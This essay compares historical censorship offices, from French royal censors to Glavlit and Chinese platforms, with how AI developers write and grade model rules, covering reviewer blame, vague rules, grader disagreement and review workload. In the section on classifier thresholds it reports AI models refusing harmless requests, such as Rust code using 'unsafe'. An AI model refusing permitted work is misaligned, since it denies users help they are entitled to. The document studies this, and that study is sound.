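If passing a forbidden work and refusing an acceptable one are equally bad for the censor, he refuses when the work is more likely than not to be forbidden. If passing a forbidden work is 99 times as bad for him, he refuses as soon as the chance exceeds 1 percent. He would then refuse all of a hundred works that each have a 2 percent chance of being forbidden, although about 98 of them are acceptable. The same mistakes may affect the state quite differently. A government that wanted useful books on tax reform could lose a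 great deal from a refusal that did the censor almost no harm.

The formula also explains why Malesherbes's principles depend on each other. When a rule is clear, p is close to 0 or 1 for most works, so frightened and calm reviewers reach the same verdicts. With a vague rule, p becomes the chance that a bishop or a magistrate will later take offence, which is seldom below 1 percent for a book on a live political question. Vague rules therefore create doubtful cases, and reviewers who fear blame tend to refuse them.

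Many of the French reports fit this account. A censor named Gaillard fully approved the memoirs of Marshal Berwick but begged the minister not to print his name in the book, because readers unfairly assumed that a censor shared the author's opinions of other people. Royal censors even turned down books that defended royal authority, for fear of the Parlements. Cadet de Saineville thought the government would benefit from an essay by a colonial deputy named Petit, which argued against the Parlements' claim to represent the nation, but he would not initial that part of the manuscript. The office sent it back for a second reading, and he refused again, saying that a quarrel with the Parlement would disturb the peace he enjoyed. Someone else wrote on his report that the part would not be printed.

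Cadet de Saineville had tried to avoid both passing and refusing the essay by leaving the decision to the minister. Let D be the burden on a reviewer of referring or delaying a work. He will do so whenever D is smaller than both pM and (1 − p)R. With M at 99, R at 1 and D at 0.5, he refers every work whose chance of being forbidden is between about 0.5 and 50 percent, which would include most difficult books.

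Referral only helps if the superior is willing to decide. In January 1785 Camus approved an essay by the lawyer Desgranges on an accused person's right to a defence. Three days later, Birn found, someone struck it from the register pending review by the chief prosecutor of the Parlement, who never replied. Desgranges printed several hundred copies at his own expense. In 1788, after the king had decreed much of what the essay proposed, Desgranges applied again. An official named Lemercier answered that he was not the one who gave permission.

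### Reviewers at risk from their own superiors

Malesherbes hoped to reduce M by protecting censors from outsiders. Communist Romania offers a rough test of that remedy, because its censors had little contact with the public. *Censors and Censorial Relations in Communist Romania* (Chiorean, 2022) describes an agency, founded in 1949, that worked in secret. Authors and publishers could not discuss a manuscript with the person who censored it. Even so, the censors cut anything that might look suspicious, because they feared punishment for overlooking a political error. Their seniors told them that dozens of prevented errors could not make up for one serious error in print. In the formula's terms, the seniors set M far above R without pressure from an outside body like the Parlement.

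Senior censors also criticized wrong refusals. In 1952 a censor demanded the removal of an entire newspaper article on electrification because it contained economic figures. His superiors reprimanded him, since the party's general secretary had already made the figures public in a report. They called such mistakes "mechanical" and complained that needless cuts weakened the party's propaganda. In June 1952 the book censors received 520 manuscripts, almost 80,000 pages, and demanded 120 cuts, or about one for every 670 pages. That rate doesn't suggest they were cutting out of panic, though it may be low partly because publishers and party officials had already vetted the texts.

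Protection from outsiders is therefore not enough if the superior punishes only misses. But some people wanted censors to carry more blame. A plan for reforming criminal law that came before the French censors included a chapter on censorship. Its author objected that the authorities could punish a writer who had obeyed his censor. He argued that the state should either abolish censors and hold authors responsible, or blame the censor for what he had approved. Blaming the censor would have been fairer to authors, but by the formula it would also have made censors refuse more.

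In the Soviet Union under Stalin, wrongly blocking a text and wrongly passing one could both be dangerous for a censor. Кухорев (2025), in *Цензура и идеологический контроль над печатью в Куйбышевской области 1930-х годов*, a study of press censorship in the Kuibyshev region, cites the transcript of a September 1938 meeting at which a censor named Yurin complained about a local party committee. The committee had ordered a newspaper to publish an article calling combine and tractor drivers wreckers and accomplices of the people's enemies. If Yurin stopped the article, the party could accuse him of sabotage and of hiding the material. If he passed it and the charges proved baseless, the regional censorship office could hold him responsible for the distortion.

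Raising R to match M would move the threshold back to 50 percent, but if both are very high, the reviewer's main concern is to avoid responsibility for any decision. An inspection of district censors in the region found that they often approved material only orally, with no written record. In Кухорев's view, this let them deny formal responsibility if a superior later found the text too lax. He also allows that censors and editors may have used oral approval to get around rules that were too strict or contradictory. Either way, nobody could later establish from the files who had approved what.

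The central authorities had given censors reason to fear punishment for being either too lenient or too strict. In 1937 a Leningrad publisher issued a revolutionary's memoir that named Trotsky, Zinoviev and other leaders who had since fallen victim to the purges. Grenlund, the censor who had passed it, faced disciplinary proceedings. That December the party leadership condemned the mass removal of books from circulation, including textbooks and Marxist classics, as the work of wreckers.

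### Longer lists

For half a century, Glavlit tried to fix vague rules by writing more of them, usually issuing a new version of its secret list every year. According to *The materiality of secrets* (Siddiqi, 2023), the first lists in the 1930s were perhaps a few pages long, while the 1987 list was 183 pages. People called it the Talmud. Officials at different levels still interpreted it differently and often reached contradictory results. People who had never seen the list assumed it covered more than it did and kept quiet about things they could legally have published.

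Some entries were concrete. Serwis Naukowy UW's *Controlled silence* (2025), an account of research by the historian Kamila Kamińska-Chełminiak, mentions more than 300 forbidden topics, including earthquakes, fires, rising food prices, photographs of cities and the number of tractors on collective farms. A ban on tractor numbers is easy to apply, but censors also had to catch faint hints of hostility to the state, which no list could name in advance.

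Even a rule that bans specific facts can be disputed. In 1951 a Romanian censor told a copy-editor to remove industrial production figures, which the agency had recently added to its secret lists. The copy-editor handed him a red pencil, pointed to the number 1946 elsewhere in the issue and invited him to strike that out too, since it might also be a production figure. Frequent changes to the rules caused further trouble. In 1952 censors ordered the University Library in Bucharest to take all technical books published between 1918 and 1944 off the general shelves. By the time the librarians had done so, new guidelines covered only some of those books, and the censors had to reverse the order.

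The longer list did not produce uniform decisions, though it may have made them somewhat more consistent. Nobody seems to have measured whether Glavlit's censors agreed with each other more often in 1987 than in 1935.

### Vagueness that serves the authority

Despite its defects, a vague rule can be useful to the people who write it. Malesherbes admitted that the heads of the book trade had usually put all responsibility on the censor, with a vague instruction to let nothing dangerous through. If a book then caused a scandal, they could say that the censor had ignored his instructions.

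Batke and Edelson make a similar argument about China. The authorities send platforms orders about particular cases but no complete blocklist. With a complete list, a company could defend itself by pointing out that an offending post contained nothing on it. Without one, a company that cannot tell where the limit is has reason to delete anything close to it. In the formula's terms, the state keeps p uncertain and M high. Little of the harm from deleting acceptable posts falls on the state, which can also change what it forbids without having to amend a list. Unpredictable punishment would give companies even more reason to delete.

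The motive is an inference. Studies have found that blocklists differ between companies and change over time. This shows that no complete official list exists, but not why. One simpler reason is that some subjects, such as the Tiananmen massacre, are too sensitive to list, because listing them would preserve the memory the state wants to erase. The authorities can be exact when they want a specific result. In August 2023 they ordered platforms to remove a band's songs, lyrics, videos, hashtags and merchandise, named the songs, and said that criticism of the band could stay. Platforms also don't always respond to uncertainty by deleting more. Sina's disobedience shows that a company may tolerate some risk when strictness would drive users away, that is, when its R is substantial.

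Open wording can also serve legitimate purposes. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) points out that legislators sometimes leave a law ambiguous so that they can agree on it, or so that it can cover unforeseen situations. In the American legal system, agencies then issue detailed regulations, judges follow earlier rulings, and courts can strike down a law that is too vague to guide anyone. The value of an open rule depends on such institutions to settle its meaning. French authors could at least ask for a second censor, but the paper argues that AI training has no comparable safeguards.

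### Conflicts in the rules for AI models

AI developers now write their rules in ordinary language, in documents such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution. In training, raters and grading models judge answers by these rules. Where the principles conflict or leave gaps, as *Mind the Gap* (2026) notes, the raters and the training algorithm have to choose how to apply them, and the model learns from those choices.

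In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) looked for such conflicts systematically. They took pairs of values from a list of more than 3,000 that Claude models had expressed in real conversations, and had AI models write requests that set the two against each other. In one request, a user wanted a paragraph assuring a company's board, without any caveats, that moving to the cloud would definitely halve its computing costs. Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered more than 300,000 requests. A grading model scored each answer from 0 (strongly opposed to a value) to 6 (strongly in favour). The researchers measured disagreement by the standard deviation of these scores, and found more than 70,000 requests on which most of the models diverged substantially.

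They then tested whether disagreement pointed to faults in the rules. Five of the twelve models came from OpenAI and were subject to the same Model Spec. Three grading models, one each from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, read the document and voted on whether each answer complied. The majority found fault with all five models in 0.7 percent of cases where their answers were similar, and in 9.7 percent where they diverged most. When five very different answers all seem to break the rules, there may be no answer that follows them. In some of these cases, OpenAI had told its models both to assume good intentions and to withhold dangerous information, so a model violated one of the instructions whether it answered a possible researcher or refused.

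The researchers designed the requests to be difficult, so these percentages are weak evidence about everyday use. The result also depends heavily on how many graders have to object. When one objection was enough to fail an answer, the share of high-disagreement cases in which all five answers failed rose from 9.7 to 49.4 percent. A developer can therefore make its review much stricter by requiring fewer objections, without changing the rules.

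### How far graders agree

Zhang and colleagues also compared the three graders' verdicts on 5,000 answers. Claude 4 Sonnet faulted 48.1 percent of them, OpenAI's o3 35.5 percent and Gemini 2.5 Pro 36.5 percent. Any two graders agreed on 68 to 77 percent of the answers, with an average of 72 percent. Much of that agreement could be luck, because graders who faulted 40 percent of answers at random would agree 0.4² + 0.6² = 52 percent of the time. Fleiss' kappa corrects for this by dividing the agreement above chance by the maximum possible agreement above chance. Here it is (0.72 − 0.52)/(1 − 0.52), or about 0.42, which researchers usually call moderate.

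One of the disputed answers closely resembles the French quarrel over schoolbooks. A parent planning to homeschool asked for a science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and a model supplied one. The grader o3 rated the answer compliant because it contained no false statements. Claude 4 Sonnet rated it a violation because deliberately omitting well-established theories made the curriculum inaccurate. Camus faced the same question in 1786, when he had to decide whether a textbook that omitted religion was attacking it. The rules did not settle the matter in either case. Neither model was generally more lenient. On a request about how banks assess loans, o3 flagged a missing disclaimer and Claude 4 Sonnet did not.

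To measure disagreement rule by rule, He and colleagues adapted 56 rules from Anthropic's constitution and used five open models to judge whether real chatbot conversations complied with them. For 20 of the rules, the verdicts were split in more than half of the conversations. For the rule that an answer must "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", they were split in more than 85 percent. Unanimity is a demanding standard, however. If each model independently departed from the common view in only 13 percent of cases, the verdicts would still be split about half the time.

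People sometimes agree on how to apply a vaguely worded rule. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a test of undesirable behaviour in chatbots, compares human and AI graders on nine requirements, with 20 answers for each. On whether an answer flattered the user, pairs of human graders agreed on 18 of the 20 answers (90 percent). Three leading AI models agreed with the humans much less often. The sample is tiny, but the result suggests that people can share a standard that AI models do not pick up from the written rule. Claude Opus 4.6 did better on other requirements, agreeing with the human graders at least 80 percent of the time on six of the nine.

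### Telling graders how to read, and telling them more

An experiment by He et al. offers a modern counterpart to the short instruction on prevailing principles that Artaud requested. They took the five rules that had caused the most disagreement and tested them on 5,000 conversations, giving the models one of twelve methods of interpretation borrowed from law, such as reading a rule narrowly by its wording or broadly by its purpose. They measured disagreement by entropy, −Σ P log P, where P is the share of models giving each verdict. Entropy is zero when all five models agree, about 0.72 bits when they split four to one, and about 0.97 bits when they split three to two. For all five rules, disagreement was highest or nearly highest when the models received no method.

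Almost any method reduced disagreement over an instruction to minimize assumptions about the user, but only a few did so for the rule about humanity's benefit. He et al. also had a model rewrite ambiguous rules until a single judge, applying each of the twelve methods in turn, gave more uniform verdicts. This reduced disagreement too. But if a developer tells every grader to read a rule narrowly, the graders may agree on a reading that its writers never intended.

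Berlin and Swanda (2026), in *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation*, tested the Glavlit remedy by making definitions longer. They work for Cisco, which sells AI security products, so they had an interest in labels that customers would accept. For harassment, hate speech and nonviolent crime, they replaced each one-paragraph definition with a document containing required elements, exceptions and worked examples. The harassment document is more than 300 lines long. They had models from different companies apply each document to conversations, traced every disagreement to the passage that had caused it, and drafted a correction for a person to approve.

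Models using the short definitions disagreed on 2 to 66 of every 1,000 real chatbot conversations, depending on the model and the category. With the long definitions, leading models disagreed on fewer than 3 per 1,000, and in the best case disagreement fell by a factor of 57. The long definitions settled recurring questions, such as whether abuse counts as harassment if its target is a fictional character or the chatbot itself. They also separated what the user wanted from what appeared in the conversation. If someone asks for a defamatory message about a colleague and the model declines, the intent is harmful but the content is not, which a single label would not show.

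Human raters benefited less. On 392 test conversations, groups of three people using the long document on nonviolent crime failed to agree on the user's intent at a rate of 301 per 1,000, compared with 84 for three leading models. For harassment, the rates were close, at 43 for people and 38 for models. Some raters chose a neighbouring category and stopped there, while others reacted to alarming words without working through the criteria. Berlin and Swanda conclude that the documents contain more than a person can keep in mind while labelling. That would help explain why 183 pages did not make Glavlit's officials consistent. Among the models, the small GPT-5.4 Nano disagreed with the reference model about ten times as often as the larger ones did.

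The experiment gave the models one category at a time. In *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026) examined how graders apply many rules together. They gave six models 500 conversations and 57 simplified rules from OpenAI's Model Spec. Each model judged every conversation against the whole set, and then against each rule in a separate request. Since breaking one rule means breaking the set, the two procedures should give the same verdict. In one example, a chatbot told a parent that melatonin was generally safe for a ten-year-old and suggested trying it for a few weeks. Claude Haiku 5.5 found a violation when given only the rule on regulated advice, but none when given all 57 rules.

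The procedures conflicted in roughly 10 to 30 percent of conversations when there were two rules, and in 40 to 80 percent when there were all 57. Some of that increase arises because more rules create more chances for error. If a model wrongly reported a violation in 2 percent of separate checks, it would report at least one in 1 − 0.98^57, or 68 percent, of conversations that broke no rule. But Liao and colleagues also compared verdicts on individual rules, which avoids this effect. For between 65 and 79 percent of the rules, depending on the model, the verdicts changed by more than chance would explain, and almost always towards leniency in the full set. The affected rules included some of the most important, such as staying within an agreed scope of autonomy. Because there are no correct answers to compare against, the models may have been too lenient with the full set or too strict with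 single rules.

Asking for a verdict on each rule before the overall judgment reduced the conflict for three models and increased it for two. Training a model to match its own separate verdicts worked better, and so did rewriting the rules to state how they relate to each other. Together with Berlin and Swanda's results, this suggests that developers should write detailed rules but have the grader apply them one at a time. That takes more computing, and someone still has to decide which rule prevails when two conflict.

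The graders were lenient, whereas the French censors were severe. This contrast fits the idea that fear of blame made the censors severe, because a grading model has no post to lose, but it is only weak support because the reviewers differ in so many other ways. A developer can also make a classifier as strict as a frightened censor. If the developer treats a miss as 99 times as bad as a false alarm, a classifier with accurate probabilities will block any output with at least a 1 percent chance of being harmful. Conversely, a threshold of t implies that a miss is treated as (1 − t)/t times as bad as a false alarm, so blocking at 5 percent implies a ratio of 19 to 1. Outsiders who know the threshold can ask whether that ratio is reasonable for the harm in question.

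Claude 4 Opus, one of the 2025 models that Zhang and colleagues tested, had an additional classifier aimed mainly at biological risks, and the system refused to provide a study plan for synthetic biology. In another case, the larger models refused a harmless request for code that used "unsafe", a standard keyword in the programming language Rust, while the smaller models answered it.

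## Staffing the review and what happens under overload

Even a clear rule takes time to apply. The time an office needs is a simple product:

reviewer hours = outputs × share read × time per item.

Suppose an office receives 1,000 manuscripts a year and spends ten hours reading each one. It needs 10,000 hours, or about six people working 1,700 hours each. If submissions double and the office hires nobody, manuscripts will wait unless the reviewers skip some or read faster.

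The formula also gives a rough staff figure where the records lack one. Chiorean does not say how many people read the almost 80,000 pages that Romania's book censors received in June 1952. If each page took two minutes, the reading would have taken about 2,700 hours, which is the work of about 13 people at 200 hours each that month.

### From five works a year to 10,000 items a day

French royal censors had a light load. Cerf counted more than 170 of them in the last quarter of the eighteenth century, and nearly 17,000 works in the registers for 1769 to 1788. That is about 850 works a year, or five per censor. The true figure was probably higher. The number of censors grew every year, so fewer shared the work early on, and the count comes from the registers of the royal seal, which tacit permissions bypassed. But even at three times that rate, a censor would have had more than three weeks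 for each work.

Some censors clearly used that time. The censor who handled the history of the American revolution read both volumes, initialled the first, then reread it. Another assured the director that he had read and reread a manuscript on the origins of Norman place names. The censors' main financial reward was a pension of 600 livres after twenty years' service.

At the other extreme, a worker at a major Chinese search engine said in a 2024 interview (cited by Batke and Edelson) that frontline staff, the first people to see flagged content, inspect more than 10,000 items a day. Over an eight-hour shift without breaks, that is less than three seconds per item. Second-line reviewers, who monitor the frontline staff's work, check about 50,000 items a day, or one every 0.6 seconds. Nobody can read a paragraph that fast, so they presumably scan many items at once and stop at the odd ones.

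These figures come from one worker, whose shifts may have been longer than eight hours. Even a twelve-hour shift would allow only about four seconds per item on the front line. Filters have already removed the obvious cases, so the remaining items should need more thought than average. The worker said that people were necessary because they could detect subtleties that machines missed, but three or four seconds is very little time to do that.

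### Plays, spies' memoirs and Weibo posts

British theatre censorship fell between these extremes. Every new play needed a licence from the Lord Chamberlain, a court official whose examiners read the scripts. In a House of Lords debate (Hansard, 1912), Lord Newton, who supported the system, said the office had rejected only 30 of 7,000 plays in ten years. Since a parliamentary inquiry in 1909, it had passed about 1,800, required changes to 14 and refused 12. By 1912 there were two examiners, so at 700 plays a year each would have read about 350, or roughly one a day.

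That pace was possible partly because few plays needed a second reading. If an examiner objected to something, the Lord Chamberlain looked at the play and circulated it to an advisory committee of five eminent men, who each read it and attached a written opinion. If one play in twenty went to all five, the committee would add an average of only a quarter of a reading per play.

The number of refusals understates the examiners' work. The inquiry heard that they had plays modified almost every week, but only 14 altered plays were counted in more than two years, so most changes probably went uncounted. Refusals also varied independently of the workload. The Star (Christchurch) (1926), a New Zealand newspaper, reported that the office had banned 16 of 710 plays the year before. The number of submissions had hardly changed since the 1900s, but the share refused had risen from 0.4 to 2.3 percent,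 so either the plays or the standards had changed.

The CIA's load, by contrast, rose steeply. Current and former employees must submit their writing to the agency's Publications Review Board, which checks it for classified information. Rebecca H. (2016) reports in *The “Right to Write” in the Information Age* that the board reviewed 42 works in 1977, 148 in 1980, between 200 and 400 a year from then until 2003, and more than 1,800 in 2010. Part of the increase came because the board took over reviewing current employees' writing from their supervisors after a controversial book appeared in 2004. The FBI's count also rose, from 69 works in 2000 to 223 in 2013.

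Government Executive's *A Long Line of CIA Authors* (2007) described CIA reviewers as straining under about 100 submissions a month, compared with 300 in all of 2000. The work had begun in 1976 as a part-time duty. The agency set up a full-time board in 2007, according to Intelligence Community News' *How the CIA's Publications Review Board safeguards the nation*.

*The Velocity of Censorship* (Zhu, Phipps and colleagues, 2013), which tracked Weibo posts closely enough to detect a deletion within a minute, estimates how many censors the Chinese microblog would need to read every post. It assumes that a censor can scan 50 posts a minute. At 70,000 new posts a minute, Weibo would need 1,400 censors at any moment and 4,200 over three shifts (Slashdot, *Researchers Put Numbers On China's Microblog Censorship*). These figures are not counts of actual employees. If each censor worked five days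 a week, Weibo would have to employ 5,880, or 588 if software cleared nine posts in ten.

| Review | Reviewers | Items | Items per reviewer | Refusals or cuts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French books, 1769–1788 | Over 170 in later years | Nearly 17,000 | About 5 a year | No total | Cerf |
| British plays, ten years to about 1909 | Two in 1912 | About 7,000 | About 350 a year | About 30 refused | Hansard |
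| British plays, 1925 | No figure | 710 | Unknown | 16 refused | Star (Christchurch) |
| Romanian books, June 1952 | No figure | 520 | Unknown | 120 cuts demanded | Chiorean |
| CIA authors, 2010 | No figure | Over 1,800 | Unknown | No figure | Rebecca H. |
| Weibo, 2013 estimate | 4,200 needed | 70,000 a minute | 24,000 a day | No figure | Zhu and colleagues |
| Chinese search engine, 2024 | No figure | No figure | Over 10,000 a day | No figure | Batke and Edelson |

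### A short-staffed office on the Volga

Кухорев found an overloaded censorship office in the files of the Kuibyshev region from the 1930s. Articles piled up unchecked at the newspapers because the journalists were away visiting farms and factories and the censors lacked the time. Issues often went to press a day or two late, which annoyed subscribers and printers. Censors sometimes had to work from unedited copy, and they let through spelling mistakes and the occasional factual blunder.

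The censors earned 600 to 700 roubles a month, more than the regional average, and received special rations. But their wages came late, they lacked office space, and many left. Their replacements often had little preparation. One new censor, Zhestkova, had almost no editorial experience and received ten minutes of instruction. The next day her superiors put her in charge of a store of "enemy" publications that her predecessor should have destroyed.

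The regional office also ran an eight-day course for press workers, including censors. Its 64 academic hours covered international affairs, Marxism-Leninism, the Bolshevik press, the correct presentation of texts and the protection of state secrets. Кухорев considers this far too short to teach the profession properly, though it suited a state that wanted many loyal workers quickly. His evidence consists largely of complaints and inspection reports, which record problems more often than routine work. The files show that the office was under strain, but because he gives no number of texts per censor, we can't tell how much extra staff would have helped.

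### Waiting

An office that receives more than it can read builds up a backlog. If it can review 100 works a month and receives 120, then after a year 240 works are waiting and a new one will wait 2.4 months. Queues form even when capacity is sufficient on average, because work arrives unevenly. In the simplest model, with one reviewer and random arrivals and review times, the average wait before a review starts is u/(1 − u) times the average review time, where u is the fraction of time the reviewer is busy. The average wait is therefore four review times when the reviewer is busy 80 percent of the time, and nineteen when the reviewer is busy 95 percent of the time.

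The CIA's board is supposed to answer within 30 days. Manuscripts that mention other agencies' secrets must also go to those agencies, which Rebecca H. notes can easily push the review past the limit. In 2017 a House committee ordered new rules by the end of the year to make review faster and more uniform across the government. Unredacted's *SCOTUS Refusal to Hear Prepublication Review Case* (2022) was still calling for an update.

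Some delays have little to do with workload. The CIA convened a special committee to review the memoir of its former director George Tenet, and the review took about a year. In the Soviet Union, any text that mentioned atomic energy, even a science fiction story, had to go through a separate censorship office. *Glavlit* (Vladimirov, 1972), an account by a former Soviet journalist, describes cases in which that office kept material for five months. The office worked a little faster after the editors of Pravda, the party's main newspaper, complained to the leadership, so a shortage of staff was probably not the whole explanation. Vladimirov says that superiors punished censors only for haste and leniency and praised them for being slow. French censors, with their five works a year, could be slow too. Showing that overload caused a delay would require knowing the size of the backlog as well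 as the length of the wait.

When review happens before publication, delays mostly hurt the producer, so the authority has little reason to hire. Vladimirov's magazine had to set aside nine to eleven days of each monthly schedule for censorship and corrections. Rebecca H. warns that long delays tempt authors to publish without permission or drop their projects. One former CIA director went to print before the board had finished its review and suffered no apparent consequences.

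When review follows publication, delays hurt the authority, because people can read the text until it is deleted. According to Global Voices, the Weibo study found that 30 percent of deletions came within half an hour of posting and 90 percent within a day. The researchers chose to follow users who were likely to write about sensitive subjects, so deletions of ordinary users' posts may have followed a different pattern.

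### Skimming

Reviewers can also spend less time on each item. The best evidence that they skim comes from calculating the time available per item, as with the search-engine worker's three seconds. Romania's agency set a reading pace for its book censors and expected a censor to read and proofread a whole newspaper in less than an hour and a half. One local paper there printed on its front page that the country must reduce "the communism of raw materials", where it meant "consumption". The censors withdrew the issue but could not find the 80 copies already sold. A hurried reader could easily miss such a slip, though Chiorean does not say that haste was the cause.

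The censorship files don't show how much accuracy suffers under overload, because they don't compare the same reviewers judging similar texts at different speeds. More time doesn't guarantee accuracy, though. In the 1970s a panel of senior CIA officers reviewed a 578-page manuscript by Victor Marchetti, a former colleague, and demanded more than 300 deletions. Marchetti contested many of them in court, and 168 remained at the end of the legal negotiations. The agency may have dropped some of the others as concessions rather than because they were mistakes, but even senior officers with time to review the manuscript had not produced a list that the agency could fully defend.

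French censors initialed every page of a manuscript, which proved that someone had turned the pages but not that anyone had read them. A click on "approve" after three seconds is equally weak evidence that a reviewer read an AI output.

### Informal approval

Busy offices also drop parts of the procedure. Censors in Kuibyshev gave some approvals orally, which saved paperwork but also protected them from blame, so the practice does not prove that they were overloaded.

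According to Vladimirov, Glavlit's instructions allowed only a publication's most senior editors to deal with the censor. Publishing houses and newspapers produced more than those editors could physically handle, so Glavlit tacitly let more junior staff deal with the censor.

He also describes an informal tactic for risky manuscripts. The editor would telephone the censor, apologize and ask to send the manuscript over for a "consultation" before it reached proof. The censor, flattered to be asked, often made one or two trivial corrections and passed it. Vladimirov knew of censors who defended rather daring texts to their own superiors after such a consultation. Informality therefore changed some decisions as well as speeding them up, and it favoured the editors who knew their censor best.

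### Hiring whoever is available

Under time pressure, offices also appointed people who could not do the work well. Кухорев cites research on the Urals, where party committees chose censors for their party membership rather than their qualifications, and many censors left because of low pay and poor housing. According to Vladimirov, when a provincial censor fell ill, the regional office sent a replacement or asked a local party secretary to stand in, because newspapers could not be published until someone had reviewed them. Even at the CIA, the main reviewer might be the author's own supervisor, who had other urgent duties and no formal training in judging manuscripts.

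Weak staff in one office can create work for another. Romania's provincial branches had too few people to specialize, so the same censors handled newspapers, printing houses and foreign books. In 1951 inspectors from Bucharest toured twelve cities and concluded that the local censors were not taking their work seriously enough. The central office did not trust them with literary reviews and radio scripts, and checked their decisions itself. It set up a training directorate in 1952, with tutorials and regular seminars, but officials could not claim to have a body of professional censors until 1957.

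Turnover makes training less worthwhile. If a reviewer needs three months to learn the job and stays for a year, a quarter of the payroll goes to people who are still learning, and experienced colleagues must spend time teaching them instead of reviewing. Chinese companies seem to recruit censors continually. Batke and Edelson cite a study that found more than 1.7 million advertisements for censorship-related jobs between 2015 and 2022, and a press report that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, had over 3,000 censors in a single Chinese city. We can't tell from the advertisements how many were for new jobs and how many were to replace people who had quit.

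### Reading less

The best documented response to overload is reviewing fewer kinds of material, because offices usually had to write their exemptions down. Lord Newton told the House of Lords that reviewing music-hall acts in advance would take the staff of an entire government department. Music-hall acts therefore remained exempt while every play was examined, although music-hall audiences probably needed at least as much protection as theatre audiences.

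Other offices exempted producers they trusted. The Romanian Academy and the Communist Party's own publishing house did not have to send their manuscripts to the censors. Members of the party's Central Committee held the key editorial posts there, so control had moved inside the publisher. Publications from the Soviet Union and its allies also entered the country without a licence. Robert Wallace, a former head of the CIA's technical service, has proposed a faster route for "frequent fliers", authors who have been through review several times without trouble. This could save many hours, but a good record shows only that an author's earlier books were safe, and a faster route would make a lapse harder to catch.

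An authority can also ration submissions. On its *Publications Review Board* page, the CIA tells staff to submit no more than two résumés or similar documents a year, to reduce waiting times. It also lets them adapt an approved résumé without another review if they add nothing new about their work at the agency, which avoids repeat reading at little risk. The CIA has been less successful at avoiding repeat work on books. Several authors resubmitted passages that it had already cleared and found them blacked out. The agency's inspectors complained in 1981, and again in 2009, that reviewers could not easily search earlier releases. A good index would have saved time and made decisions more consistent, which none of the other responses to overload does.

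### The load from AI outputs

If a developer's models produced a billion outputs a day and people spent one minute reading each, the developer would need about 2.1 million reviewers working eight-hour shifts. Vladimirov guessed that Glavlit employed at least 70,000 people. At the same pace, a staff of that size would read about 3.4 percent of the outputs.

Time and share read make an enormous difference:

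| Share of a billion daily outputs that people read | Reviewers at one minute each | Reviewers at three seconds each |
|---|---|---|
| All | 2.1 million | 104,000 |
| 1 percent | 20,800 | 1,040 |
| 0.01 percent | 208 | 10 |

One minute is little time for a review. A reviewer who reads 250 words a minute needs 72 seconds just to read a 300-word answer, before checking a fact or consulting the rules. Agents can take far longer to review. If an agent leaves 50,000 words of logs, reading them once takes more than three hours, and the harmful step may be a single command.

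People can therefore read only a small fraction of the outputs, and a classifier usually decides which. If it flags 1 percent and each flagged output takes a minute to review, the developer needs 20,800 reviewers. Raising the threshold so that the classifier flags only 0.1 percent reduces that to 2,080, but more harmful outputs will get through. A developer with 2,000 reviewers may then choose a threshold that fits its staff. An outside assessor should ask whether the developer based the threshold on the number of reviewers or on the severity of the harm.

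Human raters who compare answers for training don't face a backlog of public demand, because the developer decides how many comparisons to buy. At five minutes each, 100,000 comparisons would take about 8,300 hours, or roughly five people for a year. Careful rating on that scale is affordable, but developers may be tempted to cut the cost further by setting quotas. A rater with only a few seconds can judge an answer's tone and layout but cannot check its calculations. A platform moderator who skims may miss one post, but if many raters favour confident answers that they had no time to verify, the reward model can learn that preference and apply it to every later output.

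Tight quotas also sit badly with detailed rules. People already struggled to apply Berlin and Swanda's long definitions, and hurrying them would hardly help.

An AI developer has some options that the censorship offices lacked. It can limit how many tasks an agent takes on until reviewers catch up. It can also have ordinary software, not the agent itself, list the agent's consequential actions separately so that a person can find them quickly. To measure how many errors its quotas and shift lengths cause, it can give raters outputs whose correct verdicts it already knows, then compare their error rates at five minutes per output and at thirty seconds, and in the first and last hours of a shift.

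## What producers leave out before review begins

An office that can't read everything may still control what people write if authors expect trouble and leave out the risky parts themselves. This self-censorship takes none of the reviewer's time. It is also hard to study, because authors seldom record what they decide not to write. *Approve, Ban or Enforce Compliance* (2025), the introduction to a journal issue on Russian literary censorship, mentions that scholars can search drafts for cuts and rewording, or search published works for signs that the author was avoiding something. Neither method can detect books that nobody started, so to estimate how many there were, historians and economists have compared what people published under different degrees of control.

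### Palmer's argument

In *Tools for Thinking About Censorship*, the historian Ada Palmer argues that most censorship is self-censorship, and that an outside power deliberately cultivates most of it. According to Palmer, every major censoring regime spent more on encouraging self-censorship than on destroying books, because encouraging it is cheaper. Removing a book from thousands of homes requires officials to search each one, whereas a public burning or the arrest of an author frightens many families into destroying their own copies. Some families will keep the book, but a search would miss some copies too. Palmer gives an illustrative rather than measured figure for the difference, putting the cost of the display at a thousandth of the cost of the search.

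In this account, punishment works best when it is visible and unpredictable. The authority leaves most offenders alone and publicly punishes a few. It prefers to punish people who are well connected but have little power of their own, such as newspaper editors, because the news will spread and others like them will feel at risk.

Palmer also uses this idea to explain some odd uses of staff. The Roman Inquisition of the sixteenth century constantly complained that it was short of staff, yet its trained Latin readers spent hours inking out passages in books they could have burned in seconds. Catholics were free to own Konrad Gesner's encyclopedia of animals, but wherever Gesner thanked a Protestant colleague, the inquisitor or the owner had to cross out the words "learned and excellent". Palmer argues that the black patches reminded later readers and authors of the Inquisition's power. A simpler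 explanation for part of this work is that crossing out a few words kept a useful book available. The Inquisition also licensed some readers to own restricted books if they made the cuts themselves, which saved its staff work.

Palmer's main case is the trial of Galileo in 1633. Palmer argues that the trial was meant to frighten other thinkers, such as René Descartes, because inquisitors who only wanted to silence Galileo could have had him killed, whereas the trial made him more famous. Descartes was about to publish a book when he heard about the trial. He took it back from the publisher and rewrote it in a more orthodox form, even though he was living in the Dutch Republic, where the Inquisition could not reach him. The episode is good evidence that one trial can change a book by someone who was never a defendant, but weaker evidence that the inquisitors intended this effect. Palmer infers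 their purpose from the result, and they may simply have wanted to punish Galileo.

### Why a few punishments can be enough

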